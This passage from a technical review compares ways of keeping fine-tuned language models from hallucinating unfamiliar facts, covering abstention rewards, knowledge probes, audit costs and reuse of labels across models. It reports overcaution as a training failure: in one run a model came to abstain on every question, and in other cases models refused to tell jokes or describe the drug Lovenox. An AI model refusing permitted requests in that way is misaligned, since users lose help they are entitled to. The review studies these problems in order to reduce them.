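The second row is a filter, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between filtering and changing the training. Multiplying accuracy by length gives about 7.2 correct and 8.8 false claims per biography for prerequisite learning, and about 6.3 correct and 9.1 false for the filter. However, the filter was crude, because it kept or dropped whole subjects according to the model's accuracy on questions or the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. It did worse than no filter on two of the three tasks.

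Prerequisite learning also avoids the hardest part of an audit, because the developer knows which invented facts the model has learned. Liu and colleagues used this to teach refusals by leaving some invented facts out of the first step and training the model to respond "I don't know" when asked about them. Their model correctly answered 54.9% of known questions and declined 85.6% of unknown ones, compared with 53.2% and 85.3% for a model trained to refuse real questions it had failed. Their model still declined a third of the known questions. The method has so far worked on narrow tasks built around one subject at a time, and a mixed set of instructions would be harder to invent.

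### Preference training and OLMo 3

In the later stages of training, the model can learn from its own scored responses instead of imitating facts supplied by a better-informed author. To measure how much these stages help, Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of OLMo 3 7B Instruct after SFT, after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, and after reinforcement learning. They compared these with two models of their own, trained from the same base model on Open Assistant. The false-claim figures below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

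| Version | Biographies declined (of 500) | Correct claims | False claims | Biographies: supported | WildHalu: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,470 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,210 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,520 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| SFT on Open Assistant | 3 | 5,347 | 8,990 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
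| Recall Rewrite on Open Assistant | 120 | 3,730 | 4,160 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

On biographies, the later stages removed more than half of the false claims without losing any correct ones, which was better than Recall Rewrite did. On WildHalu, they made almost no difference, and Recall Rewrite did better. The two approaches used very different data, so the comparison can't show which is better in general.

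It also doesn't show that learning from its own responses made the model more accurate. About 15 of the 21 points gained on biographies came at the DPO stage, and many of the responses used in that stage came from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the pairs contrast a preferred response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Alibaba's own Qwen3 4B Instruct declined 243 of the same 500 biographies, so OLMo may have copied Qwen's habit of declining. In that case, the refusals originally reflected what Qwen knew and may match OLMo's knowledge only roughly.

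The reinforcement learning stage did use the model's own responses, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes no reward for admitting ignorance. Its scorers check mathematics, code and instruction following, and a language model rates general conversation.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than silence

Other researchers reward abstention directly. The usual scheme, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets it out, has the same form as the one Kang's team used. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so answering pays when the model's probability $p$ of being right satisfies

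$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

*TruthRL* (2025) sets the penalty for a wrong answer at $\lambda = 1$, so the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 3 would raise the threshold from 50% to 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for "I don't know" instead, which moves the threshold in the same way.

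Models can learn to abstain far too often. The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated early training. Abstentions score highest in these groups, so training reinforces them. In one run the model soon abstained on every question. All its responses then scored the same, so it stopped learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically.

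KARL builds a knowledge probe into training. A question counts as known if any response in its group is correct, and the model then loses a point for abstaining; otherwise it gains a point for abstaining. In the first stage, half of the data uses a simpler reward, given only for correct answers, so that the model practises recall before it learns to abstain. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions.

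| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| R-Tuning (SFT with "I don't know" for uncertain examples) | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| TruthRL's fixed penalty | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

R-Tuning requires an audit before training. The fixed penalty needed no audit, and it produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning at a similar refusal rate. KARL was less cautious than the fixed penalty but produced more right answers, and it scored higher even under TruthRL's own scoring, with 26.0 points per 100 questions compared with 23.4.

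Like SliCK, KARL's probe can mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. If a model is right one time in ten, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of containing a correct one, and the model then loses a point for saying that it doesn't know. These methods also need questions with an answer key. Gao and colleagues say that scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined works poorly for long responses, and most alignment datasets contain long responses.

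### What each remedy protects

| Remedy | Effect on facts already known | Does it teach the model to decline? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Prevents most forgetting | No | An early copy of the model |
| Attention layers only | Prevents most forgetting in a small model | No | A choice of which weights to train |
| KnownPatch | Restores most of the lost accuracy | No | A small set of known examples |
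| Replay | Reduces forgetting | No | Old facts to rehearse |
| Prerequisite learning | More accurate answers; forgetting not measured separately | Only with added refusals | Every fact in the data, restated, or invented data |
| Rewards for abstention | Can suppress correct answers | Yes | Questions with an answer key |

Preserving old facts doesn't by itself teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. The self-distilled model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, so, like the ordinary model, it was trained to answer unfamiliar questions confidently. Training only the attention layers might even encourage guessing, because a model that can't store the new answers can still lower its loss by learning the blind guess that Kang's team described. Kaplan's experiments would not have detected this, because they tested only facts that the models had some knowledge of.

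A developer mainly worried about forgetting therefore has good reason to try self-distillation before running an audit. Rewards can also teach a model to abstain on short factual questions without an audit. The case for filtering is strongest for long responses, which mix known and unknown claims and for which reward methods are least developed.

Researchers have tried only a few combinations of these methods. *Gradual Learning* pairs filtering with replay, and KARL uses a probe in its rewards. In FLAME, Lin's team trained the model on responses it had written itself, then used preference training to improve factual accuracy. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether Recall Rewrite's gains add to those of later stages. None of these studies combines claim-level filtering with self-distillation, KnownPatch or rewards for abstention.

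The last of these combinations looks the most promising. Reinforcement learning can reward an abstention only if the model sometimes produces one. When KARL's first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage never restored the behaviour. A model trained on Recall Rewrite's data already declines some questions, mostly about subjects it knows little about, so reinforcement learning would have abstentions to reward. It could also correct the model's refusals to tell jokes or describe Lovenox, if the scorer counts needless refusals as mistakes.

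## Cost, reuse across models and use by developers

Most of the cost of a claim-level audit comes from using another model to write the questions. When Becker and colleagues ran Recall Rewrite on 3,468 demonstrations from Open Assistant, they spent $43.98 on calls to GPT-5 mini, or about 1.3 cents per demonstration.

| Step | Cost | Needed again for another base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the responses into claims | $1.98 | No |
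| Write the questions | $27.64 | No |
| Grade the base model's answers | $10.92 | Yes |
| Rewrite the responses | $3.44 | Yes |

If the cost rises in proportion to the number of demonstrations, auditing the 70,000 instructions that Wan and colleagues used would cost about $890, and auditing a million would cost about $12,700. But the cost depends on the number of claims. The Open Assistant responses contain about 18 claims each, so a dataset with twice as many per response would cost about twice as much to audit.

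The base model must also generate its own answers. Recall Rewrite needs ten for each claim it tests, or about 115 per demonstration, so a million demonstrations would need about 115 million answers. SliCK uses 170 answers per question and needed more than 15 million to sort one collection of trivia questions. It has no outside fees, because a program compares the answers with the target. But generating 170 answers for each Open Assistant claim tested would take 6.8 million answers in total, compared with about 400,000 for Recall Rewrite.

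The outside calls cost about the same whichever base model the developer tests, but sampling takes more computation for larger models. A model with 400 billion parameters needs roughly 100 times as much computation per token as Qwen3 4B. For anyone training a very large model, $12,700 is a small sum, so sampling is probably the bigger obstacle. Becker and colleagues say that large datasets will need cheaper probes, and they consider Recall Rewrite better suited to diagnosis than to preparing all of a developer's data.

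### Ways to spend less

A developer can skip checking prompts that need no facts. Knowledge Consistent Alignment and FLAME both sort prompts this way, but Recall Rewrite processes every demonstration. Skipping requests for jokes and drawings would have saved money and stopped the rewriter from replacing those responses with refusals. Some facts may then go untested, as in the earlier example of the wedding toast. Nobody has measured how much money this step would save in Recall Rewrite or how many unknown claims it would let through.

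Recall Rewrite could also stop asking once the verdict is certain. A claim fails if three of its five questions draw a contradicting answer, so a claim like the one about dark matter fails after three answers. If the model instead answers three questions correctly both times, the claim passes regardless of the other two, so six answers are enough. Stopping then would cut sampling and grading by 40% to 70% on clear cases without changing any verdict. But the developer would have to run the questions in rounds, which is slower than sending them all at once.

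Before paying for a full audit, a developer could test a random sample. Testing 500 demonstrations would cost about $6 in outside calls and should estimate the share that is unknown to the model to within two or three percentage points. That might be enough to decide whether the rest is worth auditing, but it could miss a small topic the model knows nothing about, the kind where Dang's team found the most damage.

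Cutting the number of samples across the board is riskier, since SliCK's labels became less reliable with fewer prompts.

### Borrowing another model's labels

Reusing an audit's results for other models would save much of the work, but the results don't always apply. Wan's exam flagged the largest share of the dataset for Pythia 7B, a smaller share for Llama-2 7B and the smallest for Mistral 7B. This ranking roughly matched how much the models hallucinated after ordinary fine-tuning. Pythia did worst on all four sets of questions, and Mistral did better than Llama-2 7B on three of them.

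Two models may have similar numbers of unknown claims but differ in which claims they don't know. Recall Rewrite classified 8,199 claims as unknown to Qwen3 4B and 7,685 as unknown to OLMo 3 7B. If the two sets were unrelated, about 1,580 claims would be in both by chance. The overlap is presumably much larger, because both models will have missed many of the most obscure facts. If it were 5,000, a developer who reused Qwen's labels for OLMo would keep 2,685 claims that OLMo doesn't know and cut 3,199 that it does know. The overlap would be easy to count from the labels that Becker's team released, but nobody seems to have published a count.

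Gao and colleagues, who developed KARL, write that developers must probe each model separately because what a model knows is specific to it. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) tested this. It sampled ten answers to each training question in TriviaQA and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. For every other question, the target response was an admission of ignorance. The researchers then trained Llama-2 7B Chat on labels made from its own answers, and two more copies on labels made from the answers of Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B.

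| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Declined, unknown to Llama | Declined, known to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 28.6% | 6.0% | 46.2% | 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 3.3% | 50.7% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.9% | 1.7% | 53.1% | 36.4% |

The researchers counted correct answers and appropriate refusals as truthful. On that measure, the model scored 74.8% with its own labels, 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's. They concluded that labels have to be specific to the model.

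However, the borrowed label sets contained many "I don't know" answers, which alone would make a model decline more often. The $d'$ measure used earlier, which captures how well a model tells known questions from unknown ones separately from its general readiness to decline, is 1.18 with Llama's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. Mistral's labels therefore taught Llama to make this distinction nearly as well as its own did, and the main difference was that they made it more cautious. Models of similar size probably find many of the same trivia questions hard. Borrowed labels might therefore be good enough for choosing which claims to test first, though nobody has tried this on long responses or between models of very different sizes.

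### What a new base model needs

A new base model has usually learned from different or more recent text, and it may be a different size, so its answers have to be sampled separately. The claims and questions from the Open Assistant audit would work for any base model, so apart from sampling, only the grading and rewriting would have to be done again. Those two steps cost $14.36, about a third of the original bill, or roughly $4,100 for a million demonstrations, not including the cost of sampling.

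Searching the pre-training data might give a result that every model trained on that data could share. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) counts a question as answerable if a training document directly contains the necessary information. It looks for such documents first by matching tokens, then by comparing embeddings. Searching the data also avoids the problem of a model failing to recall a fact it has stored.

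However, searching the training data for a fact doesn't show whether the model learned it. A search would treat Llama-2 7B and 13B alike, although Wan's exam found more gaps in the smaller model. Searching also requires access to the pre-training data, which many developers of open models don't release. The study used the search to judge answers to questions, and the method's value for auditing demonstrations is untested.

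### Llama 3's knowledge probe

Meta described a knowledge probe of its own in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The stated principle is that training after the base stage should teach the model to "know what it knows" and should not add knowledge. The probe creates new training examples in six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
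3. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

Suppose the passage says that the Velmar Bridge opened in 1931. A model that gives a different wrong year each time would get a refusal as its training target. The model from the earlier examples, which is right about 40% of the time, probably would not, because its answers are not consistently wrong. Vague answers don't lead to a refusal either, which makes sense because an answer like "in the early twentieth century" contains no invented facts.

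Meta's probe doesn't need an outside model, and the judge can check answers against the passage. But the judge is also Llama 3, so it may misread a passage in the same way as the model it is judging. The passage may also be wrong. Meta acknowledges that pre-training data contains errors and contradictions, and it collected a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics where these are common.

Gekhman and colleagues cite Llama 3 as a case where developers made sure the training examples matched the model's knowledge, but the probe Meta describes only adds examples and doesn't audit existing demonstrations. A demonstration written by a human annotator could still contain facts that Llama 3 had never learned. Meta also doesn't say how many answers it sampled, how it defined "consistently", or how much the added examples reduced hallucination.

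### Gemma 4's hedges and refusals

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives even less detail about its method. The model's developers included data that encourages it to attribute statements to the text in its prompt, to hedge and to refuse. They report that this improved factuality scores without lowering others, but they give no figures. Their list of what they filtered out includes personal information, unsafe responses, duplicates and examples in which the model misidentifies itself, but not facts unknown to the base model.

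The Gemma 4 report doesn't specify whether the developers chose hedges and refusals separately for each model size. This matters because the five models range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters and presumably know different amounts. If they all trained on the same examples, some refusals would concern facts that the largest model knew, and some confident answers would contain facts that the smallest did not. In Kang's experiments, refusals that didn't match a model's knowledge taught it little about its limits.

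A company may also run a knowledge audit without mentioning it in its technical report, so these two documents can't show how common the practice is.

### Languages, tools and specialist fields

Becker's audit covered only English, and only the first exchange in each conversation. A result in one language may not hold in another. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) tested four 7-billion-parameter models in 13 languages. On average, a model got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6% in its best single language and 11.8% in a typical one. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that more recent models still have such gaps.

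An auditor should ask the base model about a claim in the language of the response. Even if an English test shows that the model knows a claim, training on the Japanese version may still teach it to state something it can't recall in Japanese. Testing every demonstration in its own language costs no more than an English audit of the same size, but a dataset translated into 13 languages would need 13 sets of answers.

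Tool use changes which facts the model has to know. When a model searches the web before answering, the search results supply some of the facts, and an auditor should exclude those from the audit, as with facts stated in the prompt. The model's knowledge also determines whether it should have searched. Meta's report says the developers of Llama 3 added simple questions answered without tools, taken from datasets of easy mathematics and trivia, to stop the model from using tools needlessly. Developers could use a knowledge probe to choose these questions according to what the particular model can answer, and to pair questions about facts it doesn't know with a search instead of a refusal. None of the studies here tested an audit designed for this.

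There is also little evidence on large models. Recall Rewrite's published tests used base models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 trained on its own labels was truthful on 80.6% of questions, compared with 74.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. This result is encouraging, but the larger model could also answer more of the questions correctly, and the test used short trivia questions.

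In specialist fields, the weak point may be the outside model that writes and grades the questions. If GPT-5 mini misunderstands a claim about a drug interaction, it can write a misleading question and then mark a correct answer as a contradiction. The finished model might then refuse to discuss a drug it knows well, as happened with Lovenox. Becker and colleagues suggest adding human checks, and a hospital or law firm would have good reason to pay for these. Specialists would need to correct the claims and questions only once, because developers can reuse them for later base models, but any uncorrected mistakes would carry over into every new audit.
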